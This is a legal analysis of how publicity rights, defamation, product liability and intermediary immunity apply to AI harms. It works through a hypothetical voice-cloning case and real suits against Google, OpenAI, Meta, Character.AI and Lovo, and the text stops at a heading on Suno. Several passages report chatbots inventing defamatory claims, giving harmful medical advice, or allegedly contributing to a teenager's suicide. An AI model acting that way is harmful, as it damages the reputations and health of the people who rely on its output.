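# Publicity Rights, Defamation and Product Liability for AI Harms: Which Law Applies First and How It Affects Developers

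## What a claim over an AI harm has to prove, and against whom

Artificial intelligence has brought courts new kinds of harm but, so far, few new rules. In civil suits, judges therefore start with older law, and the type of harm determines which law they use. The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, face, voice and other identifying features. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, and product liability covers injuries from defective products. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over false statements that Google's Bard chatbot had allegedly produced. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law" and decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents.

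A hypothetical case shows how a single AI service can give rise to all of these claims. A developer trains a model that can imitate voices and answer questions. A second company, the deployer, builds a service on the model and sells it to the public under its own brand. The owner of a furniture shop gives the service recordings of a well-known singer, uses it to make an advert in her voice without her consent, and posts the advert on a video platform. Someone else asks the service's chatbot about the singer and is falsely told that a court convicted her of fraud. One of her fans asks the chatbot how much of a medicine to take, follows its wrong answer, and ends up in hospital. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a similar real claim by a Florida pastor, who says that ChatGPT's medical advice led to a delay in treatment and a massive pulmonary embolism.

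### The parts of a claim

The singer and the fan must each have an interest that the law protects. The singer's interests are her reputation and control of her voice, and the fan's is bodily health. Each must also show that a defendant's conduct harmed that interest, and ask for a remedy a court can order.

On conduct, the main division is between fault liability, where the claimant must prove intent or carelessness, and strict liability, where the claimant need not. Ahn's *DCJ Damages Compendium South Korea* explains that a claimant under Article 750 of Korea's Civil Act must show an unlawful act, intent or negligence, damage, and a causal link between the act and the damage. Under Korea's Product Liability Act, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, a manufacturer must compensate for damage to life, body or property caused by a defect in the product. The fan would have to prove a defect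 but not carelessness, though the tests for a defect can raise many of the same questions about what the maker should have done.

Fault is hard to prove against an AI company because no employee chose the harmful sentence. OpenAI made a similar argument in a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it said it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that could have prevented the attack. Judges do not always accept automation as an excuse for not knowing something. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money to fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram sued Meta, which replied that software had reviewed the adverts with no human involved. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court for Northern California, found this reply "confounding" because Meta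 had chosen to screen adverts with software and could not plead ignorance on that basis. Eric Goldman, a law professor, complains in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that the judge moved too quickly past the question of when a machine "knows" something. The complaint is fair, and the question will arise in every AI case that depends on fault.

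Causation can be just as hard to prove. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months, and his family is suing OpenAI. The company responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, citing terms of use that bar teenagers without a parent's consent (Lawler, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, 2025). The fan can expect similar questions about what other medicines were involved, whether the screen carried a warning, and whether the fan would have taken that dose anyway.

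The last part of the claim is the remedy. One remedy is an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, which can come long before a trial. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing in May. The woman who feared him had sued days before the order. In some countries a claimant also has to prove less to get an injunction than to get money. LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court's judgment of 28 May against Google, rests on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets a court order a person to end an unlawful interference even if that person was not at fault. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

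Actual damages are money for the loss that the claimant can prove, which for the fan means hospital bills, lost wages and pain. The singer's loss is harder to measure. She would never have sold the shop her voice, so she cannot point to a cancelled contract, and the advert may not have reduced her ticket sales. Where a statute sets a fixed sum, known as statutory damages, the claimant can recover it without proving the size of the loss. This makes small claims worth bringing, and a company that commits the same small wrong many times can owe a large total.

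### The possible defendants

For the voice advert, the singer has four possible defendants. The shop owner chose her voice and used it to sell furniture. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview from the law firm Wiley, warns companies that their own AI-made marketing can lead to this kind of claim. The deployer's service produced the recording, the developer trained the model behind the service, and the video platform showed the advert to the public. She has to prove different things against each of them because each did something different, and more than one may be liable for the same thirty-second recording.

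The chatbot's answers leave fewer people to sue. The person who asked about the singer did not write the sentence about fraud, and the fan did not introduce the error in the dose. That leaves the deployer and the developer. An outside claimant can rarely tell whether the mistake came from the model's training or the deployer's setup, so claimants sue widely. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died after using the companion chatbot service Character.AI, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The judge kept all of them in the case at the first stage. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group on Garcia's side, she alleged that Google had significantly helped Character.AI's operations and knew of the dangers.

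A plaintiff also needs a defendant who can be found and can pay. The shop owner may be judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to cover an award. A scammer may be impossible to find. Plaintiffs in two suits much like *Bouck* blamed criminal networks in China for the fraud but sued Meta. In *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, the law firm Matheson says claimants in Europe are also likely to pursue the platform, because they think it has more money than whoever made the content.

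### Who makes the rules

In the United States, state courts and legislatures make most of the law on publicity, defamation and defective products, so the singer's rights depend partly on which state's law applies. Congress can override state law, and has done so for online services.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive, the form used for product liability, sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation, a process called transposition. Reputation and likeness remain largely matters of national law. The Munich judges had to work through these layers before reaching the dispute itself, a publishing house's complaint about false statements in Google's AI-written search summaries. The EU's data protection regulation did not help the publisher because it protects only natural persons. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence,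 offered at most a complaint to a market surveillance authority and left other remedies unchanged. The EU rules on which country's law governs non-contractual claims exclude personality rights, which protect a person's dignity and identity. The court therefore applied German law, which extends a personality right to businesses.

Korea has a civil code supplemented by special statutes. Shin & Kim note that most claims over defective products are brought under the Product Liability Act or the general clause of Article 750. Under Article 1 of the *Civil Act* (2022), if no statute covers a matter, courts apply customary law and, failing that, "sound reasoning", in the English text from South Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation. This gives judges some discretion when a harm is new.

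### Intermediary immunity

A claimant who can prove every part of a claim may still lose to a rule that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal statute of 1996, a service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A service loses this protection if it is responsible, even in part, for the "creation or development" of the content, the phrase at the centre of Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) on the *Bouck* case. Section 230 still works well against claims over third-party content. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed, with permission to amend, a proposed class action over cryptocurrency scam apps that third parties had placed in Google's app store.

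Whether Section 230's shield covers words that a model writes is in dispute. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, according to the magazine Reason. Jess Miers, a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued in a piece summarised by GZERO Media that the user should carry the responsibility because output depends entirely on the user's instructions. That argument has some force against the shop owner, who asked for that singer's voice, but much less against the fan, who asked an honest question and got a wrong number.

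AI companies have not agreed on whether Section 230 protects them either. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had raised several defences but not Section 230, and took this as a sign that the company doubted that defence would work. OpenAI does invoke Section 230 against the Raine family. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to remove generative AI from the statute's protection.

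The clearest judicial reasoning so far comes from two rulings Judge Seeborg issued on 24 March 2026. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Meta's advertising tool, Advantage+ Creative, to generate text and images for their adverts. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that Meta had created the wording even though its tool would not have produced it without the scammers' prompts. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scam adverts. Section 230 defeated that claim because the scammers alone had chosen to put the plaintiffs' likenesses into false endorsements, and Meta's distribution tools were neutral about content. In the invented case, the deployer that generated the singer's voice resembles Meta in *Bouck*, and the video platform resembles Meta in *Suddeth*, though Section 230's exception for intellectual property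 may let some likeness claims through.

*Bouck* is weaker authority than it looks, because Seeborg was ruling on allegations and dismissed the case in June on another ground. If Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was about Meta misleading people into buying shares, and a federal statute bars suits of that type under state law. Eric Goldman treats this on his blog as a familiar trap, in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 then defeats the claim.

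According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a judge in the same district held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a site does not lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate users' posts. The firm's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) advises companies to keep features that generate new content clearly separate from those that only recommend other people's, because the protection weakens as a feature comes closer to producing original content.

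In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services big and small will have to fight long and costly suits. A criticism on Techdirt, the blog of Masnick and Beadon, is that Section 230 was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases early. The ruling also gives claimants leverage, since a defendant who must go through discovery and trial has more reason to settle.

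The European counterpart, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (2022), exempts a host from liability for illegal material stored by a user, provided the host does not know of the material and removes it promptly on learning of it. Matheson explains that the exemption covers only hosts in a neutral role, and that two recent judgments of the EU Court of Justice made neutrality easier to lose. A host loses it by either knowing of the content or controlling it, including through an algorithm that decides what reaches the public. Ordinary indexing and recommendation do not end the exemption. Even when a host loses the exemption, the claimant must still prove the claim under national law.

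All of this assumes that someone else supplied the content. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that generative AI functions like platforms and search engines but fits existing legal categories badly, and Ershad (2026) argues that it unsettles the old distinction between an intermediary and a content creator. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had done so for a chatbot, and gave OpenAI four months to comply with the strictest tier of duties (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The classification concerns supervision and does not settle who is liable for a false statement.

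The Munich court LG München I held that an AI search summary was Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the protection given to search engines. A user had typed in a publisher's name and accepted the suggested word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The summary began by confirming the suspicion, then tied the publisher to an unrelated company, a connection none of the linked pages made. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that readers could check the links. The court disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure and contained new assertions, and because only Google could influence the system that produced them. It added that a reader's ability to check a statement does not excuse the person who makes it, just as it does not excuse a newspaper whose front page misleads people who read no further. The court also reasoned that the linked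 websites had never made the statement, so if Google had a search engine's protection, the victim of a falsehood that was not obvious on its face might have had no one to sue.

Four days later a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes a trademark suit over AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The court treated the summaries as a search format because each statement matched a linked result. The two rulings are consistent if the test is how far the output departs from its sources, and on that test the chatbot's invented fraud conviction is closer to the Munich case. However, the Munich ruling is only an interim order from a court of first instance, and The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that Google plans to appeal.

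## The right of publicity in US states and its extension to AI replicas

The right of publicity gives the singer whose voice was cloned to sell furniture her most direct claim. According to *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026), a plaintiff typically has to show that the defendant used her identity without her consent and gained a commercial advantage, and that harm resulted. Courts read "identity" broadly. A name or photograph counts, and so can a catchphrase or prop if the public would recognise her from it.

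Harm is usually the easiest element to prove, since a court can treat the fee the claimant would have charged as her loss. She does not have to show that an advert fooled anyone or hurt her reputation. California's statute covers only knowing use, but the state's judge-made version of the claim does not require knowledge, so a shop owner who honestly believed that a licence existed could still be liable under it.

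Consent is normally given by contract. A performer licenses her face or voice for certain media, places, products and dates, and an advertiser that keeps using it after the end date does so without permission. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA agreed on terms for digital replicas with the advertising industry in April 2025. Producers must give 48 hours' notice and get written consent, and a replica that replaces in-person work costs 1.5 times the normal session fee. Terms like these also give a judge or jury a market price for an unlicensed clone.

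The right of publicity varies widely by state. According to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited by Rijo, 35 states recognised it as of 2020 and 25 had statutes. Protection after death lasted 20 years in Virginia and 100 in Oklahoma.

### From privacy to property

The right of publicity grew out of privacy law. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 posters for Franklin Mills flour. After a public backlash, the legislature passed what are now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, which forbid the use of a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. A person can promise not to sue under a privacy right of this kind, but she cannot transfer the right to a business to enforce.

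That limit was at issue in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Haelan had contracts for the exclusive use of baseball players' photographs to sell its gum, and its rival Topps obtained photographs of some of the same players. If the players had only a privacy right, they had merely promised not to sue Haelan, and Haelan had nothing to enforce against Topps. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the players had a separate "right of publicity" that they could license exclusively. The decision let companies hold and enforce rights to a person's likeness, which is one reason record labels and film studios are now so interested in replica laws.

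The Supreme Court has heard one publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). A television station filmed Hugo Zacchini's human cannonball act at a fair and showed all 15 seconds of it on the news. By five votes to four, the Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the broadcast. The majority was concerned that people who could watch the whole act at home would have less reason to pay to see it. The decision allows states to protect performers, but news programmes rarely show an entire act, and lower courts have had little guidance on uses of less than a whole act.

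The closest precedent for a voice clone is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler for a car advert, but she declined. The agency, which had a licence for the song, then hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound like Midler's record. The Ninth Circuit held that Ford and the agency had appropriated Midler's identity, and a jury later awarded her $400,000.

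The decision has two limits that matter for AI. The court described deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, so the ruling gives less help to an unknown narrator. It also held that section 3344 of California's Civil Code did not apply because the voice in the advert was the backup singer's own, so Midler won only on the judge-made claim. A clone built from recordings falls somewhere between a singer's own voice and another person's imitation, since the sound is new but every feature of it comes from the original voice.

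*White v. Samsung* (1992) broadened the idea of identity. Samsung's advert showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board, and the Ninth Circuit let Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, sue over it. The robot was not a likeness under the statute, but viewers immediately knew whom it represented. Judge Alex Kozinski warned in dissent that the right had grown too broad. His concern has more force now that a short prompt to an image generator can produce something that merely brings a celebrity to mind. Newer replica statutes mostly avoid this problem by covering only realistic imitations.

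### What copyright, trademark and privacy law leave out

Copyright protects works fixed in a recording, on paper or in a file, and a voice itself is not a work. Under federal law, copyright in a sound recording also does not stop another person from making an independent recording that imitates it, however closely. If the shop owner copied the singer's recordings into the AI service, whoever owns them, such as the singer's record label, might have a claim, but it would concern the copying rather than the resemblance.

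Copyright can also defeat a publicity claim. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that federal copyright law displaced a singer's claim over a licensed sample of her recording, because her complaint was in substance about the use of a copyrighted work. The claim in *Midler* survived because nobody had used Midler's recording. An AI clone that sings new words looks more like *Midler*, so a singer might have a stronger claim over an imitation than over a sample.

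The singer could also sue for false endorsement under federal trademark law, but she would have to show that the advert was likely to confuse people about whether she backed the shop. A clear label reading "AI-generated, not endorsed" would weaken that claim. It would matter much less in a publicity claim, which is based on the use of her voice itself.

Appropriation of name or likeness is the privacy tort closest to the right of publicity, and some states do not separate the two. It traditionally compensates a person for the indignity of exposure, so it suits a private person whose face appears in an advert better than a celebrity who sells endorsements. The claim normally ends at death. False light, another privacy tort, covers misleading portrayals that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, so a false endorsement that only shows someone praising a product is unlikely to qualify.

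### The state statutes compared

Tennessee's legislature acted first on AI cloning with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which amended a 1984 statute and took effect on 1 July 2024. The earlier law did not list voice. The amended law covers a person's voice, whether real or simulated, which removes the problem Midler had with California's statute. It also applies outside advertising, to anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public and to the distributors of some cloning tools.

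California passed two laws on digital replicas in September 2024. AB 1836 extended the state's right of publicity for dead people to cover digital replicas, including those in films and recordings. AB 2602 voids a contract clause that lets a digital replica replace a performer's in-person work if the clause does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and the performer was not represented by a lawyer or union. New York and Illinois have adopted similar contract rules. These rules limit what performers can sign away, but they do not apply to someone who makes a replica without a contract.

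| Law | Whom it protects | After death | Uses it covers | Damages | Makers of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, with the ELVIS Act | Everyone | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | Advertising and sales; knowingly making an unauthorised voice or likeness public | Actual damages plus profits | Covered if the tool's primary purpose is unauthorised reproduction of an identifiable person |
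| California, section 3344 | Living people | No protection | Knowing use in advertising or on products | The greater of $750 or actual damages, plus profits | No specific rule |
| California, section 3344.1, with AB 1836 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | 70 years | Advertising and products; digital replicas in films and recordings | At least $10,000 for a replica | No specific rule |
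| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Living people | No protection | Advertising or trade without written consent | Actual damages, with punitive damages for knowing use | No specific rule |
| New York, section 50-f | Dead people who lived in New York | 40 years | Advertising and products; replicas of performers in some works | The greater of $2,000 or actual damages, plus profits | No specific rule |
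| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | Everyone | 50 years | Commercial purposes; knowingly distributing an unauthorised replica | The greater of $1,000 or actual damages and profits | Covered if they help a violation after learning of it |

Fixed statutory damages are small, except those California sets for deceased people. A living Californian with no market for her voice might recover $750, which is less than a lawyer would charge to review the case. The fixed sum hardly matters to a famous plaintiff, because she can prove the market price of her endorsement.

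California also protects dead performers more than living ones in one respect. AB 1836 covers replicas of dead performers in films and songs, while section 3344, which applies to the living, mainly covers advertising and merchandise. The difference may exist because living performers can speak up and bargain for themselves, but a living performer whose replica is used in a film without her consent has to rely on the older judge-made claim.

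Unlike most of the statutes, Tennessee's has a rule aimed at tools, but it is unclear how that rule applies to a general voice-cloning service. One could argue that such a service exists to reproduce identifiable voices, since every voice a customer uploads belongs to an identifiable person. Its operator would answer that unauthorised cloning is not the primary purpose, because most customers clone their own voices or have permission. The operator's reading fits the words better, and under it the act covers a site offering "celebrity voices" but not most of the industry. Plaintiffs have also sued AI companies directly, including the voice generator Lovo and the music generator Suno.

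### Free-speech limits

California's section 3344 exempts news, public affairs and sports broadcasts as well as political campaigns, so that a newspaper, for example, can print a politician's photograph without consent. Courts elsewhere reach similar results under the First Amendment. Adverts get less protection. In *White*, Samsung argued that its robot was a parody, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the defence because the joke's purpose was to sell video recorders.

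Films, games and artworks are harder cases because they are protected speech that is also sold. California's Supreme Court set out the transformative-use test in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), a suit over T-shirts carrying an artist's charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. Under the test, a work is protected if the artist has added enough creative work to make the likeness more than an imitation of the celebrity. The Stooges drawing failed because its value came from the Stooges' fame. Two years later the same court protected a comic book whose half-human, half-worm villains resembled the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter.

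Two federal appeals courts applied the transformative use test to computer-made likenesses in 2013. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* and *Keller v. Electronic Arts*, former college football players sued over video games with avatars that matched their height, build and playing position. The publisher pointed to the creativity of the games as a whole and to users' ability to alter the avatars. Both courts ruled against it because the avatars did what the athletes were famous for doing. The same reasoning would count against an AI recording in which a cloned singer simply sings. A realistic replica is by definition close to the original, so its user has to add creativity in some other way, such as through a story or a joke.

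The test does not always favour the celebrity. In 2018 a California appeals court dismissed Olivia de Havilland's suit over an actress's portrayal of her in a television drama about Hollywood, treating the portrayal as protected expression. The result would have been less certain if the producers had used a digital replica of her, since viewers might have taken the scenes for her own performance. Other states use different tests. Missouri's courts, for example, ask whether the predominant purpose of the use was to exploit the person's commercial value or to comment on them.

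A suit over the film *Avatar* has raised the question of how far a person's right to their identity extends to fictional characters. Q'orianka Kilcher, an Indigenous actress who played Pocahontas in *The New World* as a teenager, sued the director James Cameron and others in a California federal court on 5 May 2026 (Stracner 2026, *Indigenous Actress Sues Disney & James Cameron*). She alleges that Cameron used a photograph of her as the basis for Neytiri, one of the film's blue-skinned aliens (TheWrap, *James Cameron, Disney Sued Over Alleged Use of Indigenous Actress’ Likeness*). In September 2026 a judge dismissed the case but allowed her to amend her complaint (Law360, *Disney, Cameron Beat Actress' 'Avatar' Likeness Suit, For Now*).

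Kilcher can plead the case again, so the dismissal is not a final ruling on character design. If a court accepted her theory, it would matter to AI companies because image models learn from photographs of real people. A rule that protected a face as raw material, even when the audience sees someone else, would cover many more outputs than a rule about recognisable replicas. *Comedy III* weighs against her theory, since it favours works that use a likeness as one ingredient among others.

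### The NO FAKES bill

Congress has considered replacing some of these state laws with a federal right. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight.

The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives every individual, famous or not, a property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as that individual, in a work where the person did not perform or where someone has materially altered the performance. Neither a cartoon nor Samsung's robot would qualify.

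A living person cannot sell the right outright, and creditors cannot take it in a bankruptcy. The person can license it for at most ten years at a time, in a signed document that describes the intended uses. A child's licence needs a court's approval, lasts no more than five years and ends when the child turns 18. The right lasts for ten years after death, and the heirs can renew it in five-year steps, up to a total of 70 years after death, while they keep the voice or likeness in authorised public use. Having an old recording on sale counts as use, so the heirs of most recording artists could renew with little effort.

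The bill creates two kinds of liability. One covers anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public. The other covers anyone who distributes a product or service that is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A general-purpose tool falls outside this definition, and the bill gives its distributor a clear safe harbour from direct and secondary liability for replicas that customers publish. The bill does not require developers to test for cloning or to block the names of famous people.

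Defendants other than online platforms are liable only if they knew, or wilfully avoided knowing, that the replica was unauthorised. Platforms become liable after a proper notice or a court order. To stay protected, they must remove the material as soon as is practical, and sites built around users' uploads must also remove later copies that match the material's digital fingerprint. Labelling the replica as AI-made is not a defence.

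A successful plaintiff receives the greater of a fixed sum or actual damages plus the defendant's profits. The fixed sum is $5,000 per work against an individual, and $25,000 per work against a company that is not a platform or a platform that made a good-faith effort to comply. A platform that made no such effort owes $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. Courts must also award reasonable lawyers' fees to a winning plaintiff. This could matter more than any other term for people who are not famous, because it makes a $5,000 claim worth a lawyer's time.

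Much state law would survive. The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas only in "an expressive work", a term it does not define, and would preserve state replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025. These include the Tennessee and California acts and the Illinois amendments, which took effect a day earlier. States mostly could not add new rules for replicas in films or songs, but they could still legislate on sexual and election-related replicas.

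Most of the opposition concerns speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Tell Congress* (2026) argues that the bill would create a broad property right in a person's look, voice and general style and add another layer of internet censorship. The committee's text does not extend to general style, because it requires a realistic and identifiable replica. The censorship objection is stronger. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but platforms decide whether to remove a video long before a court can apply those exemptions. A platform risks damages if it leaves the video up and almost nothing if it removes it. To get the video back, a satirist must file a counter-notice with a notarised signature and consent to be sued in federal court. The platform may then restore the video, but only after at least 14 days, when satire about the week's news is out of date.

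The bill requires anyone who sends a notice to consider in good faith whether an exemption applies, and it sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowing misrepresentation. That penalty should deter a studio's lawyers more than an individual who could not pay it.

According to Complete Music Update (2026), the foundation worries that performers could license their likeness to a studio or label on bad terms, and that the bill's safeguards are too weak. The bill's text gives this some support. Works made under a licence can stay in circulation after it expires, and the limits on a licence's length and the requirement to describe the uses do not apply where a collective bargaining agreement covers replicas.

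Senator Ted Cruz raised the question of parody at the June committee hearing but still voted for the NO FAKES bill. On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. He questioned whether satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI images that President Trump shares, might break the law, according to Chapman (2026), in *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*. He also pointed to his own statute on sexual images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, as the only major AI-related bill to become law in this Congress. Coons called NO FAKES "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". After Cruz's objection, the bill still needs an ordinary vote, for which party leaders would have to set aside Senate time.

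### The singer's advert

The singer has a strong case against the shop owner in every state in the table, because he deliberately used her well-known voice to sell furniture without permission. In California she would rely on *Midler* and add a claim under section 3344, arguing that a clone made from her recordings is her "voice" even though a human mimic's imitation is not. In Tennessee she would not need that argument, because the statute covers simulations. He has no serious free-speech defence, since the advert neither comments on her nor tells a story about her. However, he may not have enough assets to pay a judgment.

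The deployer is more likely than the shop owner to be able to pay damages, but it is harder to hold liable. It sold him a cloning service and gave him the recording, but he published it. The woman whose voice was cloned would have to argue that the deployer itself used her identity for its own advantage by charging for the clone. Tennessee's tool provision helps her only if unauthorised cloning was the service's primary purpose, and in Illinois she would have to show that the deployer kept helping after it knew the use was unauthorised. Her claim is much stronger if the deployer advertised the service with her name or offered her voice in a menu, because it then made commercial use of her identity itself. The developer is further removed from the use, and none of the state laws easily covers it on these facts.

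Her claim against the video platform depends on where she sues, because courts disagree about the scope of Section 230's exception for intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a newsreader sued over the use of her photograph in adverts, and the Third Circuit held that a state publicity claim falls within the exception. The Ninth Circuit reads the exception as covering only federal intellectual property, so a platform sued in California would probably keep its immunity.

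NO FAKES would settle that disagreement because its text classifies it as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230. The singer could send the platform a notice, have the advert and its matching copies removed, and use a subpoena to learn who posted it. She could recover at least $5,000 from the shop owner, or $25,000 if a company ran the shop. She would probably recover nothing from the deployer of a general-purpose tool. The bill would give that deployer a safe harbour from the federal claim, and no current state statute provides one as explicitly.

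## Likeness claims against the companies that make the AI tools

A publicity claim is simplest when the defendant chose the replica and published it. In November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued the makers of an AI-powered sports-betting app, alleging that they used AI-generated images of him in their marketing without his consent, according to gen-ai.news' *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him* (2026). On those facts, the app's makers are in the same position as the furniture shop owner. The claim doesn't depend on which image generator they used or how its developer trained it, because James objects to the adverts themselves.

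A suit against the generator's developer is harder to win than one against a user, since the developer may never have chosen the person or seen the advert. Claimants still want to sue developers because one judgment could end copying that would otherwise take thousands of suits against users to stop. To win, they have to show that the developer itself used their identity for a commercial purpose. How hard that is depends largely on whether the company sells clones of particular people, as Lovo did, or a general music generator, as Suno does.

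### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. Lovo sold subscriptions to Genny, a text-to-speech program with a choice of voices. According to the actors, anonymous customers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid Sage $400 for recordings in 2019 and Lehrman $1,200 in 2020. The customers told Sage that her recordings were test scripts for internal use and Lehrman that his were for "research purposes only". They turned out to be a Lovo employee and, allegedly, one of its founders. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow", allegedly the program's default, and Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

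The actors sued in May 2024 under almost every law that might apply. On 10 July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, ruled on the claims as follows, assuming for that purpose that the actors' account was true.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording to investors | Survived | Lovo copied the recording itself |
| Copyright: training Genny on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The actors never explained what training involves |
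| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright law allows a new recording that imitates an old one |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a sign of who had made it |
| Federal false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo sold the clones as clones |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | A clone of a voice counts as the person's "voice" |
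| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights it did not have |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages could form a contract |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The fraud claim repeated the contract claim, and the Civil Rights Law displaced the others |

Oetken was wary of extending federal trademark law to voices because a voice actor could then sue a newcomer who happened to sound like her. He thought the state statute was better suited to the problem.

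Lovo's main defence under that statute was that New York, by adding section 50-f to protect digital replicas of the dead, must have meant to leave replicas of the living unprotected. Oetken disagreed. He reasoned that the legislature had no need to add protection for the living, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in a suit by the actress Lindsay Lohan over a video game character, that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait" of a living person. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", and he held that Lovo could not escape liability by giving the voices invented names.

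The actors also had to show use in advertising or trade. They pointed to Lovo's tutorials, promotional articles and investor presentation, all of which featured the clones. The ruling is therefore good authority against a company that puts a real person's voice in its catalogue and promotes it, but much weaker authority against a service that clones whatever recording a customer uploads, such as the one in the singer's case.

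Two smaller points in the ruling could expose developers to more liability than the main one. Claims under section 51 expire after one year, and for a photograph the year usually runs from first publication. Oetken thought it plausible that Lovo had restarted that period, because Genny kept producing new clips in the actors' voices. On that view, new claims can arise for as long as a clone is on sale. He also noted that Lovo's subscribers could themselves be liable under sections 50 and 51, which made Lovo's promise of full commercial rights misleading. A developer that makes such a promise therefore gives claimants a second ground for suing.

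The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a page on the lawsuit-tracking website ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo again moved to dismiss, but the judge never heard the motion. On 27 May 2026 the company filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, and Oetken paused the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure cannot include much for the actors' claims, and the assets would not go far among a whole class of voice actors, so the most detailed ruling so far on voice clones may never lead to a payment.

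### The musicians' class action against Suno

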